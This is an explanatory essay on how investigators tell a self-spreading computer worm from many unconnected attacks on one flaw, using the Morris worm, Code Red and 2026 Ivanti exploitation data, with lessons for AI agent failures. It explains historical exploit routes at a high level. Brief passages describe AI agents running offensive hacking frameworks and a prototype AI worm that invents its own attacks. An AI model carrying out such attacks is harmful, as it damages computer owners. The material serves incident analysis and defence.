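# How investigators tell a self-spreading computer worm from many attacks on one flaw, and what this offers for AI agent failures

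## Why many computers are broken into at once: three explanations

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person acting at each step. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* that the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. Attackers can also break into thousands of computers in a day without a worm, by attacking each one directly through a flaw in software they all run. People tend to suspect a worm in both cases because worms can spread so fast, and the owner of a single affected computer sees much the same thing either way.

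Investigators have had to tell these cases apart since 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted the early internet. The same question has recently arisen for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. If many agents start to misbehave at the same time, the behaviour may be spreading from one agent to the next, or something they all share may be causing it in each agent separately.

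### Addresses, ports and flaws

Every computer on the internet needs an address. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which still carries much of the traffic, an address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Engineers describe a block of addresses by how many leading bits they share. The addresses in a /8 ("slash eight") share their first 8 bits, which leaves 24 bits free, so the block holds about 16.8 million addresses, or 1/256 of the whole space. A /16 leaves 16 bits free and holds 65,536 addresses, or 1/65,536 of the space.

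Each of those fractions is the chance that a message sent to a random address lands in the block. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Network Telescopes* that a machine trying ten random addresses a second takes an average of 25.6 seconds to hit a given /8 and 1.82 hours to hit a given /16.

An address identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a program on it. Mail servers accept incoming mail on port 25, and web servers usually take requests on port 80. Anyone on the internet can send input to such a program. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is the input or program that uses the flaw, and the payload is whatever the attack delivers or does once inside.

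Several examples below come from a recent case. In January 2026 the software company Ivanti disclosed two flaws in a product that organisations use to manage their staff's phones. According to Telekom Security's *Mass exploitation of CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340 in Ivanti EPMM* (2026), the product's web server passed parts of an incoming request to a script that could run them as commands, and the attacker needed no password.

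Someone who has an exploit still has to find machines to use it on, usually by scanning, which means sending probes to many addresses to see which machines are open to attack. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes two simple forms: sequential scanning works through a block of addresses in order, and random scanning picks addresses from the block pseudo-randomly. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake behind a vulnerability. It stops every attacker who relies on that mistake, but only on machines whose owners install it.

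### Worms and viruses

The standard distinction between worms and viruses comes from the computer scientist Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). A worm can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines, while a virus is code that adds itself to other programs and does nothing until one of those programs runs.

Not everyone accepted this at the time. Eichin and Rochlis, who also analyzed the 1988 program, called it a virus because they considered the infected "host" to be the internet as a whole, not each computer. Others objected that researchers at Xerox had built the first programs called worms to do useful work, so a destructive program seemed to need another name. Spafford answered that intent and effect are hard to judge and that the name should depend on how the program spreads. If so, evidence of damage or motive cannot establish that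 a program is a worm.

The boundary between worms and viruses is blurred in places. Weaver and colleagues classify programs that hide their spread inside ordinary user activity, but don't need the user to start them, as worms. In an outbreak, the important difference is speed. Worms typically infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than viruses because nobody has to open a file or click on anything, while the people who clean up and repair the machines work no faster.

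### Who is doing the attacking

If the cause is a worm, someone releases it on one or a few machines, and each infected machine then scans for others, breaks in and leaves a copy that does the same. The number of new infections in any minute depends on how many machines already carry the worm and how many vulnerable ones remain. The worm keeps spreading even if the person who released it switches off their own computer.

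A single attacker with a few machines can also produce a surge. GreyNoise, a company that runs more than 5,000 sensors in over 80 countries to record scanning and attacks, tracked the Ivanti case. Between 1 and 9 February 2026 its sensors logged 417 attack sessions from eight addresses, and one server, at a hosting company in Russia, sent 346 of them (83%). On 8 February alone the sensors logged 269 sessions, about thirteen times the daily average of the week before. People associate such a sudden climb with worms, but most of it came from that one server. The payloads were also uniform. In 85% of sessions the attack only made the target look up a particular internet name, which showed the attacker that the break-in would work. GreyNoise thought someone was compiling a list of vulnerable targets for later use.

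These figures cover only the campaign's widespread probing, because sensors scattered around the internet miss an attacker who goes straight for chosen victims. One address on the public warning lists, belonging to a home router in Sweden, never appeared in GreyNoise's records.

By March, multiple groups and botnets (large sets of infected machines under one operator's command) had established themselves on systems with the same flaws, according to Telekom Security's incident team, which was working for several affected customers. The "background noise" was so high that the team did not try to say who had done what. Attackers had rapidly taken up the exploit once other people published working examples. Some only checked that their commands ran, while others installed a hidden page through which they could come back, downloaded further programs, or tried to copy out tables of user accounts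 and password histories. This is mass exploitation by attackers who need not be connected to one another, and it looks sudden because they all learned of the flaw at about the same time.

It is getting harder to tell one attacker from many. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were hitting organisations in several sectors with "agentic offensive frameworks", hacking software in which AI agents carry out the steps. The agency named Artex as the predominant framework and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Unconnected attackers who run the same framework will probably send fairly similar probes.

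Mixtures also occur, as they do in disease outbreaks. The CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes common-source outbreaks, in which many people are exposed to the same thing, such as a meal, from propagated ones, in which people infect each other. An outbreak that combines the two is called a mixed epidemic. National Geographic gives the example of a 1988 music festival where about three thousand women caught shigellosis, a form of food poisoning, and then went home and passed it on by direct contact.

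With computers, outside attacks and self-spreading can be combined in either order. An attacker can break into a first batch of machines from a list, then leave a worm on them to spread to others. The worm can also come first. Code Red II, another worm of 2001, opened a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on infected machines, and some people used it to shut down the infected web servers. Control can be mixed too, as in the worms Weaver and colleagues describe, which spread from machine to machine but fetch their updates from a central site.

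### Why finding the shared flaw settles nothing

Investigators who examine a few victims usually find the same vulnerability in each, but this doesn't rule out a worm. A worm normally needs a shared flaw too, because it carries a fixed set of exploits and can only enter machines on which one of them works. The 1988 program got into two families of computer because both ran the same standard software. According to Weaver and colleagues, Code Red seems to have infected essentially every vulnerable web server reachable from the public internet. An outsider with the same exploit and enough time would have broken into much the same servers. The list of victims therefore shows which flaw the attack used, but not how the attack reached each machine.

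Security companies call a flaw "wormable" if a worm could use it to spread, which is possible when an attack needs no password and no action by a user. Attackers can also exploit such a flaw without a worm. BlueKeep, a Windows flaw disclosed in 2019, was wormable, but the attacks on it that year did not come from a worm.

The explanations differ in where the attack on each victim came from. If a worm is responsible, the attack came from another machine that had fallen to the same attack a little earlier. In the other two cases, it came from outside the set of victims.

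| | Worm | One attacker, few machines | Many unconnected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the probes | Earlier victims, so the number of sources grows with the number of infections | A handful of addresses, not themselves victims | Many addresses, mostly not victims of this flaw |
| How varied the payloads are | Copies of one program, perhaps in a few versions | One set of tools | Many kinds, with different purposes |
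| Order of infection | Each victim falls after the machine that infected it | The order in which the attacker works through addresses or a list | No single order; several separate streams, often starting when an exploit becomes public |
| A vulnerable machine that no infected machine contacts | Stays clean | Falls when the attacker reaches it | Falls when any attacker reaches it |

The evidence in each row can be misread. Probes from thousands of addresses look like a worm, but a botnet can also send them, and its machines may have been infected months earlier in a different way. Investigators therefore need to check whether the probing machines were themselves broken into through the flaw under investigation. A single address can also be shared by many people. In the Ivanti case, four of the addresses on the public warning lists belonged to a commercial VPN, which sends many customers' traffic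 through shared machines.

Variety can mislead too. The Russian server that GreyNoise tracked used more than 300 different browser labels, so anyone counting labels would have inferred many attackers. Unconnected attackers who copy the same published exploit will look alike when they break in, and investigators can tell them apart only by what the attackers do next.

The last row, which covers what would happen to a machine if the infected ones were removed, comes closest to an experiment. Investigators can rarely observe this directly, because they rarely know every infected machine. But it is exactly what is in dispute, and investigators can judge the other kinds of evidence by how well they indicate what would happen.

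### Isolating victims and patching flaws

What defenders should do first depends on which explanation is right. *Internet Quarantine* borrows three remedies from epidemiology: prevention (fewer flaws to begin with), treatment (patching and cleaning machines) and containment (blocking traffic between infected machines and the rest). When a worm is spreading, cutting off an infected machine stops it from attacking others. If the attacks come from outsiders, isolating a victim may save that organisation from further damage, but it doesn't protect the next one, because the victim's machines aren't carrying out the attacks.

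Blocking the source can stop a lone attacker if defenders know what the source is. In the Ivanti case, defenders mostly did not know. The server behind 83% of the sessions was missing from the widely shared warning lists, and GreyNoise saw no attacks on the Ivanti flaws from several addresses that were on them. When there are many attackers, blocking addresses one by one is close to hopeless.

Patching works against both worms and outside attackers because both depend on the flaw, but it is slow. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most machines to be fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later. Moore and colleagues therefore studied containment as a defence against worms. Their simulations were discouraging, because holding back a realistic worm would require defences that reacted automatically within minutes and covered nearly all the paths across the internet.

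Today a patch may come too late even for a careful owner. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the security firm Mandiant's investigations in 2025, reports that the first attack came on average seven days before the patch was released. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Germany's federal information security office told operators of the Ivanti product to assume that attackers had got in even if they had patched on the day of disclosure.

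A worm that does not depend on any particular flaw would make patching even less effective, and researchers have built a prototype. Harper (2026), in *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers*, describes a worm that runs on an open AI model on a single graphics processor and adapts its attacks as it spreads. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, notes that the AI makes decisions that human hackers have traditionally made. The worm's victims might have no flaw in common. Disconnecting infected machines would still work against it, if anyone could do so fast enough.

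## Captured programs and machine logs: the Morris worm of 1988

In November 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers, used mostly by researchers at universities, companies and government agencies. On the evening of Wednesday 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that could run on Sun 3 and VAX computers using the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Nobody had fought a worm on the internet before. The students and system managers who dealt with it had to find out whether each machine had a separate fault, whether outsiders were breaking in, or whether the machines were attacking one another. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, by two of them (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), records almost hour by hour what people at MIT believed and what changed their minds. All times below are US Eastern.

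### A runaway program or a hardware fault

Most people who saw the worm early thought the problem was local. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab noticed odd processes some time after 10 pm and blamed "a local runaway program". His group killed the processes, the machines seemed normal again, and everyone went out for dinner. They later worked out that a program was coming in from outside by mail. The lab's link to the rest of the campus went down at 11:40 pm.

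At 4 am on Thursday Richard Basch, an MIT student, saw a single error message from a machine called paris and ignored it because he had coursework to finish. At 7:30 am Spafford found the machines at Purdue University so slow that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart.

The centre that monitored MILNET, the military part of the internet, did no better. Its staff told a meeting of investigators on 8 November that the worm's spread had looked like routine activity, since it was not unusual for several machines to go down at once (National Computer Security Center, *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting*, 1988).

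These guesses fitted what one person could see at one site, but they became implausible once people compared sites. At about 2:30 on Thursday morning, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center told a mailing list that Berkeley, San Diego, Livermore, Stanford and NASA Ames were all under attack. Five sites would not develop the same hardware fault in one night, but intruders could still have been attacking all five, so Yee's message did not establish that the program was spreading by itself.

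### Cleaned machines that caught the worm again

The worm could return to a machine after an administrator had killed it there. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) gives a timeline for the main computer of the University of Utah's computer science department. The machine's load average, the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. The worm arrived at 11:49 pm, and by 1:06 am the machine was running as many processes as it could hold and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the worms at 1:20 am, but at 1:41 am the load average was 27. Forys shut the machine down at 1:49 am. At 2:21 am, with the machine running again, the load average reached 37 even though he was continuously killing worms.

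When a worm reappears on a machine twenty-one minutes after a cleaning, something hidden on the disk might have restored it, an outsider might have returned, or a neighbouring machine might have reinfected it. Many administrators feared that the worm had secretly altered their system files. To check, Tim Shepard, a graduate student at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, loaded clean system software from tape and modified a file-search program to report low-level changes to files. By 1 pm on Thursday, he and a colleague had established that the worm had not modified any files on the machine they examined.

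Evidence from the MIT Statistics Center suggested that its machines were infecting each other. The worm had entered one workstation through a guest account with a weak password and spread from there to every machine in the centre. The staff tried for some time to get rid of it before they called for help at about 11 am. They found the constant reinfection "insurmountably baffling", but it makes sense if other infected machines in the centre were still attacking each machine after it was cleaned.

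But an outsider who repeatedly attacked the same list of targets would also reinfect cleaned machines. To rule that out, investigators had to see where the attacks came from, and several people at MIT did. At 4:51 am Chris Hanson of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that machines in Shepard's laboratory had for hours been trying every second or two to connect to several gateways, the machines that pass traffic between networks. At about 8 am Basch went back to paris, where the single error message had become many, and found suspicious logins on old accounts that should have been deleted. The machine was so slow that he got only one line out of the command that lists network connections, but it showed paris opening a remote session on a gateway that did not run Unix. An infected machine was attacking others, including one the worm could not infect. A person would be less likely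 than a program to waste effort on such a target.

Spafford collected similar evidence from other universities. Between midnight and 7:30 am, a physics department machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to break in through one service, all from machines at Cornell. The University of Pennsylvania, which had no vulnerable machines, logged 210 attempts in twelve hours. At MIT, the attacking machines had themselves been infected by the worm, which makes it hard to argue that one person at Cornell was attacking from several computers, though the Chicago log alone would fit that explanation.

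### Four ways in

By early Thursday most defenders thought the worm spread by mail. Sendmail, the standard mail program, had a debugging command that let the sender of a message run commands on the receiving machine, and many machines had it switched on. Keith Bostic of Berkeley published a fix at about 6 am. Many sites stopped their mail.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California tested the sendmail fix almost at once. At about 6:30 am Eastern time, its staff repaired sendmail on one VAX and reconnected the machine to see whether it would stay clean. The worm infected it again, which showed that mail was not the only route. The test was close to a controlled experiment, but few people heard about the result. Purdue discovered the same thing at 2:50 pm, when the worm got back into machines with repaired mail programs, and Spafford then warned others. He later noted that some sites,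 including Berkeley, had known for more than twelve hours without publicising it.

Shutting down mail also delayed the warnings. At 3:34 am Andy Sudduth of Harvard, a friend whom Morris had contacted, sent an anonymous message to a mailing list with three steps for stopping the worm. The message sat for twenty hours at a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis, and took another six hours to reach MIT. The worm could still use its other routes into machines whose managers had turned off only the mail.

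On Thursday afternoon, Milo Medin of NASA told the MIT group that the worm seemed to attack network services at random and swamp them with input. The group began to fear that it was attacking every possible service through "some unknown common flaw". If they had been right, any program that accepted input from the network might have been a way in, and closing the known holes would have achieved little.

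At about 6 pm, Ron Hoffmann of MIT's network group saw the worm trying to log in to a router from a machine that people had considered immune because the debugging command in its mail program was off. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody". The only network service on that machine that used that name was finger, which tells people on other machines who is using a computer, so the worm must have come in through finger. Berkeley confirmed this by telephone. The finger program read a line of input without checking its length, so an overlong line overwrote other parts of its memory. Bill Sommerfeld, an MIT programmer, confirmed the diagnosis by writing a harmless program that used the same mistake to send back the word "Bozo!". Edward Wang of Berkeley had worked out the finger attack ten hours earlier, but the colleague he wrote to did not read the message until the crisis was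 over.

The investigators eventually identified four routes. The Second Circuit appeals court also lists them in its opinion in the criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (1991).

| Way in | Machines open to it | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging command in the mail program | Suns and VAXes with the command switched on | Disabling the command |
| Finger service | VAXes running one Berkeley release, 4.3BSD | Checking the length of the input, or turning the service off |
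| Trust between machines | Machines set to accept certain other machines without a password | Removing the trust |
| Guessed passwords | Machines where the owner of an account had used the same weak password | Choosing new passwords |

This ruled out a single flaw. Fixing any one route left the others open, so repaired machines kept getting infected. Two of the routes relied on arrangements between machines and on people's password habits, not on a mistake in a program.

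Those two routes also give evidence of where the attacks came from. An attacker using trust has to be on a machine that the target trusts, or pretend to be. The worm could use a guessed password only after cracking it on a machine it had already infected. Entry by trust is therefore good evidence that the attack came from an earlier victim. It isn't conclusive, because the target recognises a trusted machine only by its network address, which an attacker can often forge, as Eichin and Rochlis point out.

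A skilled human intruder might also know four ways into a computer, but here the same step followed every entry. However the worm got in, it sent over a 99-line program that the victim machine had to compile, or translate into a form it could run. Besides the mail fix, Bostic's message advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, the two tools the worm needed for this step. The advice worked even against routes that nobody had yet identified. Unrelated intruders would have had no reason to depend on the same two tools, so the success of this defence was a sign that one program was using all the routes.

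### Decompiling the worm

Capturing a copy took some effort because the worm hid itself. It deleted its files once it had loaded them into memory, ran under the name of the ordinary command interpreter, and replaced its own process about every three minutes so that none ran for long. It also stopped the system from saving a copy of the worm's memory if the worm crashed. On Thursday afternoon two MIT managers obtained both the Sun and VAX versions from the Statistics Center's machines. Two students caught the VAX version while it was running elsewhere at MIT. At 11 pm on Thursday the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory connected a specially protected computer to the network to try to catch a copy, an early use of a decoy machine. The worm took more than twenty-five hours to arrive.

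The captured files held machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Decompiling a program means writing human-readable source code that does the same thing. The MIT team wanted to be able to show that their source code compiled back into the captured program. This check makes decompiled code good evidence, because a misreading is likely to produce a different program.

The students began with the text inside the program, which Morris had disguised by applying the same simple operation to every character. They had decoded most of it by 9 pm on Thursday. Morris had left in the names of many internal routines, such as "cracksome" for the part that guessed passwords. Serious decompiling started after midnight, and the MIT team finished at about 5 am on Friday, four hours before the Berkeley team. The version Seeley worked from had more than 3,200 lines.

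Investigators could tell from the code that the worm spread itself. When the 99-line program started on a new machine, it received the address of the machine that had sent it. It connected back to that machine and fetched the Sun and VAX versions of the worm, along with its own source code for use on the next victim. Each copy therefore came from the attacking machine, which had to be running the worm already, and not from a central source. A log could at most have recorded that two machines had been in contact.

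Decompiling also showed what the worm would not do, which mattered to administrators deciding whether to wipe their disks. Logs cannot show that a program won't delete files later, but the worm's code contained nothing that would destroy data and no delayed action. The worm also did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone. Seeley reports that at least one institution erased all its disks anyway because its managers were frightened.

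Investigators could also see from the code why machines were overloaded. Morris had meant each new copy to look for another copy on the same machine, so that one of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, and a copy due to quit went on attacking for at least a quarter of an hour, by Seeley's count. Spafford guessed from the code that Morris had included the exception to defeat administrators who might set up a fake worm to make real ones quit. The Second Circuit gave much the same reason, and added that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would try to infect a machine that already had it.

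Investigators who read the code at three in the morning also made mistakes. The draft that MIT distributed on 8 November wrongly gave the worm's chance of checking for another copy as one in fifteen. The team also assumed that the worm used the standard password-encryption routine from the system library, but it used a special version that Seeley measured as more than nine times as fast.

Watching the worm run therefore helped. The MIT team set up two workstations, separated from the main network by a bridge, with equipment to record the traffic. They could not infect their target until they had decompiled enough of the program to know how to start it, and they had it running by 3:40 am on Friday. The code included routines for attacking randomly chosen addresses, but the team never saw such an attack while the worm ran, and Eichin and Rochlis concluded that the routines did not work.

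### The address at Berkeley

The most serious misreading involved a Berkeley machine called ernie. On Thursday evening the students found its network address inside the worm, in a routine that seemed to send a message there. People at Berkeley did not know why. If infected machines were reporting to ernie, someone might be collecting a list of victims, and perhaps the worm's author worked at Berkeley. MIT staff watching the network thought they saw packets going to ernie and replies coming back.

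Shepard had data that could test this. On Thursday morning he had saved hundreds of megabytes of packet headers from a part of the MIT network that contained infected machines. A packet is a small unit of network traffic, and its header contains the addresses of the sender and the recipient. The recordings were on a machine that was still disconnected, so he went back to his laboratory around midnight to look through them. Within an hour or two he called to say he had found no unusual traffic to ernie.

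The recordings were good evidence because Shepard had made them before anyone suspected ernie, so nobody's expectations could have influenced them. They were not conclusive, because the routine ran in only about one copy in fifteen, and a few infected machines might have sent nothing while he was recording. The code removed the remaining doubt. Morris had tried to send the message with a function meant for a different kind of network connection, so the attempt failed every time. Yet MIT's draft of 8 November still described the worm as sending a byte to ernie, an error that is easy to make because someone reading code can easily see what the author meant it to do and miss that it fails.

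Nobody worked out why the address was there. Seeley reports that administrators at Berkeley never found a program on ernie to receive the messages, and both he and Spafford thought Morris might have added the routine to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

### Logs that did not name the attacker

Few machines had records as useful as Shepard's. The most important was prep, a public-access computer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from which several sites believed they had caught the worm. Its system logging had been broken for two weeks, according to Seeley, and nobody made backups of its disks. It was supposed to forward its log messages to another machine, but that machine was down. By the time anyone looked at its login records, the earlier part was gone. Eichin and Rochlis thought someone might have deleted it deliberately, and Seeley suspected the worm's author.

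On other machines the logs survived but did not record where the attack came from. Before attacking a machine, the worm often tested whether it would accept a connection to telnet, a remote login service, and hung up at once. This caused the telnet program to log an error message with the time but not the caller's address. The Media Lab's log contains nine of these messages between 26 October and the afternoon of 2 November, and many more from 9:48 pm that day. Eichin and Rochlis assumed that the first nine came from ordinary connections that had broken off, but they might have come from early tests of the worm. The callers' addresses would probably have settled the question.

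They recommended logs that identify where a connection comes from, and pointed out that administrators need to keep them. Logs grow quickly and people rarely read them, so many systems delete them automatically. Some sites had to install new logging programs in the middle of the outbreak. The Army laboratory was better prepared because its regulations required every computer to have its own defenses, and its machines recorded every attempt to get in. The worm reached only one or two of its machines.

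### Cornell or MIT

The gaps in the logs left investigators unsure where the outbreak had begun. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center studied the mail logs at Cornell and found tests of the mail attack from 19 October onward. On 2 November someone started the finished worm there at 5:01:59 pm, and it infected a second Cornell machine at 5:04 pm. Others, including the astronomer Clifford Stoll, believed that the worm had started from the MIT laboratory. Investigators could not tell from the logs whether the 5:01:59 pm run was a last test or the release itself.

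The published times from the next few hours don't agree either. Spafford puts the infection of prep at about 6 pm Eastern time and that of a machine at the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 pm. Seeley gives about 6 pm and 6:24 pm Pacific time, or 9 pm and 9:24 pm Eastern. A witness at the November meeting also placed the RAND infection at about 9 pm. Somebody probably copied a Pacific time as an Eastern one. Prep was therefore infected either one hour or four hours after the Cornell entry, and a three-hour error is enough to change the apparent order of infections.

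The courts settled the question. The Second Circuit stated that Morris had released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from him at Cornell. The FBI's 2018 anniversary article, *The Morris Worm*, adds that he hacked into the MIT machine from his terminal at Cornell, which explains why investigators found traces in both places.

### The estimate of 6,000 machines

The best-known figure from the outbreak, 6,000 infected computers, goes back to Thursday night, when a Boston television crew came to MIT. Two MIT officials told the reporters that the internet had 60,000 machines and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call this 10% "a pure guess". Journalists applied it to the whole internet, and some reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines without explaining the calculation.

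An accurate figure for MIT would have been little help in estimating infections elsewhere, because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer and sites differed in how many they had. Other estimates were lower. Stoll thought that the worm had infected about 1,000 machines by 4 am on Thursday, and Spafford put the final share of machines infected below 5%, or fewer than 3,000. According to a report from Stanford, however, the worm reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus alone, which would leave few infections for all other sites under Spafford's limit. Nobody counted infected machines as the worm spread, so there is no reliable curve of its growth.

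## Scanning signatures seen by network telescopes: Code Red

In 2001 researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) were recording the traffic that arrived at a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses with no computers behind them. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so almost all the traffic comes from scanning, attacks or mistakes. When the Code Red worm appeared that July, infected machines that picked addresses at random soon hit some in the block, and each packet they sent there carried the sender's address. The UCSD group could therefore count infected machines around the world from one place, whereas the investigators of 1988 had to gather logs one site at a time and never got a proper count.

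A list of machines that send probes doesn't show why they do so, since an outsider's scanning tool sends probes too. The group therefore used a scanning signature, a regularity in the probes that identifies the program sending them, and then checked the signature against the worm's code.

### How much a telescope misses

Suppose an infected machine sends *r* probes a second to addresses picked uniformly at random, and a telescope covers a fraction *p* of all IPv4 addresses. The chance that at least one probe lands in the telescope within *T* seconds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*), and the average wait for the first one is 1/(*rp*) seconds.

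Moore, Shannon and Brown estimate in *Code-Red* that an infected machine sends roughly 11 probes a second. At that rate, the average wait for a probe to arrive is 256/11 seconds, or about 23 seconds, at a /8 telescope and 65,536/11 seconds, or about 99 minutes, at a /16. The machine sends 39,600 probes in an hour, and the chance that all of them miss a /16 is (1 − 1/65,536)^39,600, or about 55%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

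| Telescope | Addresses | Average wait for the first probe | Infected machines missed after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16.8 million | 23 seconds | Almost none |
| /16 | 65,536 | 99 minutes | 55% |
| /19 | 8,192 | 13 hours | 93% |
| /24 | 256 | 18 days | 99.8% |
| One address | 1 | 12 years | Practically all |

A telescope's size also affects how precisely investigators can date an infection. The first probe to arrive gives only the latest time at which the machine could have started scanning. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore and colleagues calculated that for a machine sending ten probes a second, a /8 telescope gives 99% confidence that scanning began no more than two minutes before the first recorded probe. For a /16, the same confidence requires a window of more than eight hours, so an order of infections worked out from a /16 alone would mostly reflect chance.

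Conversely, if a telescope receives *n* probes from a machine, the machine probably sent about *n*/*p* in total, which gives an estimate of its scanning speed. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) used this method on machines infected with a program called Crackonosh, including only those that seemed to be switched on all day. The estimates clustered around 12.4 and 22.7 packets a second and stayed similar over three and a half years. The researchers could compare these speeds with what the security company Avast had found by taking the program apart.

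Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that carried web traffic. A TCP sender transmits its data only after the other side answers an initial packet, and a passive telescope never answers. The UCSD recordings therefore showed each probe's source, destination and port, but not the exploit that would have followed.

### Two versions of one worm

Code Red exploited a flaw in an indexing extension that came with most versions of IIS, Microsoft's web server. The extension failed to check the length of its input, as the finger service had in 1988. The security company eEye found the flaw and published it on 18 June 2001. That month CERT, a US centre that coordinated responses to internet attacks, warned that an intruder who exploited the flaw could gain complete control of the machine.

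Moore, Shannon and Brown date Microsoft's patch to 26 June, but the security bulletin urging administrators to apply it immediately gives 18 June as its original date (Microsoft, 2001). Administrators therefore probably had 24 days, not 16, to install the patch before the worm appeared on 12 July.

On 13 July, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret of eEye received logs of the attacks and worked through the night to disassemble the worm, turning its machine code into readable instructions. They named it Code Red after the soft drink that kept them awake and the words "Hacked by Chinese" that it put on some web pages. The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. It existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the machine could be infected again.

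This first version spread slowly because every infected machine tried the same lists of addresses in the same order. Programs usually calculate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Code Red's author had used fixed seeds, so newly infected machines mostly tried machines that were already infected or could not catch the worm.

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, machines infected with a second version of the worm began to probe new addresses. This version was identical to the first except that it chose a different random seed on each machine. In less than fourteen hours the researchers counted 359,104 infected addresses, with a peak of more than 2,000 new ones a minute. The number grew exponentially for much of the day, as expected of a worm. Some printers, routers and modems with web interfaces crashed or restarted when the worm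 tried to attack them. Many owners' machines were infected while they were installing the patch. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, an earlier analysis by Moore and Shannon (2001), lists Microsoft's update site among the victims.

Most of the infected machines stopped scanning in the hour before midnight UTC, when the worm's code switched from spreading to attacking the White House site. Unconnected attackers around the world probably wouldn't have stopped at the same time. But a single operator could have told the machines to stop, so the researchers needed more specific evidence linking the probes to the worm.

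### The 23 addresses

Before the Code Red outbreak, between 100 and 600 machines sent unsolicited connection requests to the UCSD telescope in any two-hour period, probably to look for vulnerable computers. The number varied with the time of day and the day of the week. When the first version of the worm began to spread slowly on 12 July, its probes were mixed in with these requests.

The researchers noticed that the machines that seemed clearly infected had all probed the same 23 addresses in the /8. This could not be chance, because two machines that each sent 23 random probes into a block of that size would have only about one chance in 32,000 of hitting even a single address in common. The researchers therefore counted a machine as a candidate for the worm if it probed those 23 addresses, and treated other probes as background.

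At this stage the filter was only a pattern in the traffic. An outsider with a tool that scanned a fixed list of addresses could have produced the same pattern, and the researchers had found it by looking at machines they already believed were infected. They needed a way to predict the 23 addresses without using the traffic.

The researchers got the disassembled worm from eEye and found the part that chose targets. The worm started 100 threads (strands of a program that run side by side), each with its own fixed seed and so its own list of addresses. The researchers rewrote the number generator in C and ran it to produce the start of each thread's list. The addresses on these lists that fell in their block were the same 23 addresses.

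This is strong evidence because the worm's code fixed the lists, so the researchers could not adjust the prediction to fit. A different tool would have probed the same addresses only if it used the same generator and seeds. The 23 addresses came between the 8th and 59th places in their lists, so a newly infected machine probed all of them within fifteen minutes and the telescope recorded new victims almost at once. A smaller telescope would probably have missed the pattern, because a randomly chosen /16 inside the same block would have had less than a one in ten chance of containing any of the 23.

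The fixed lists also allowed a second test, because the worm could infect a machine only if the machine's address was on one of them. The researchers could therefore check the probing machines against the lists. The first three machines to probe the telescope were not on any list, so Moore and colleagues concluded that someone had broken into these three directly and planted the worm to start the outbreak.

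Investigators knew the worm's targets in advance, which brought them unusually close to seeing what happens to machines that no infected machine contacts. Only three infected machines were missing from the worm's lists. They were the earliest, and someone launching a worm by hand would have to infect the first machines directly. If outsiders had been attacking each victim separately, there would have been no reason for unlisted addresses to appear only at the beginning.

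The locations of the three machines did not show who was responsible. One appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one in Atlanta, and one in Foshan, in southern China. An attacker can plant a worm on a machine in another country as easily as on one nearby, and the researchers found no evidence for or against the involvement of Chinese hackers.

Matching signatures in the telescope data show that many machines are running the same program, but an operator could have installed it on all of them from one place. Disassembling the program showed that it copied itself to new machines, but not how many it had reached or where it started.

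### Counting infected machines

The second version had no fixed list, so the 23-address filter could not detect it. The researchers counted a machine as infected if it sent connection requests for port 80 to at least two different unused addresses in their networks.

The two-packet requirement is meant to exclude floods of connection requests, which have nothing to do with worms. Someone trying to overwhelm a server can put a random false sender address on each request. If the target is an address in the telescope, the recording shows many machines that each seem to have sent one packet. A random false address rarely comes up twice, so the requirement removes most of these apparent senders. A worm that spreads over TCP can't fake its address this way, because it needs the target's response, which goes to the sender address on the packet.

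The rule does not exclude ordinary scanners, which also send many probes. This made little difference on 19 July. Even 600 new scanning machines in every two-hour period would have added up to only 7,200 over the day, or about 2% of the total. A few days earlier, while the worm was still in its first version, the background was comparable in size to the outbreak, and the researchers needed the signature to separate the two.

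The two-probe rule has little effect at a /8 but a large one at a /16. Within an hour, a /16 receives at least one probe from about 45% of machines scanning at Code Red's speed, but two or more from only about 12%. Moore and Shannon plotted the data from the UCSD block separately from the data of two /16 networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The worm was the same, but the count from the smaller networks rose more slowly because they took longer to detect each victim.

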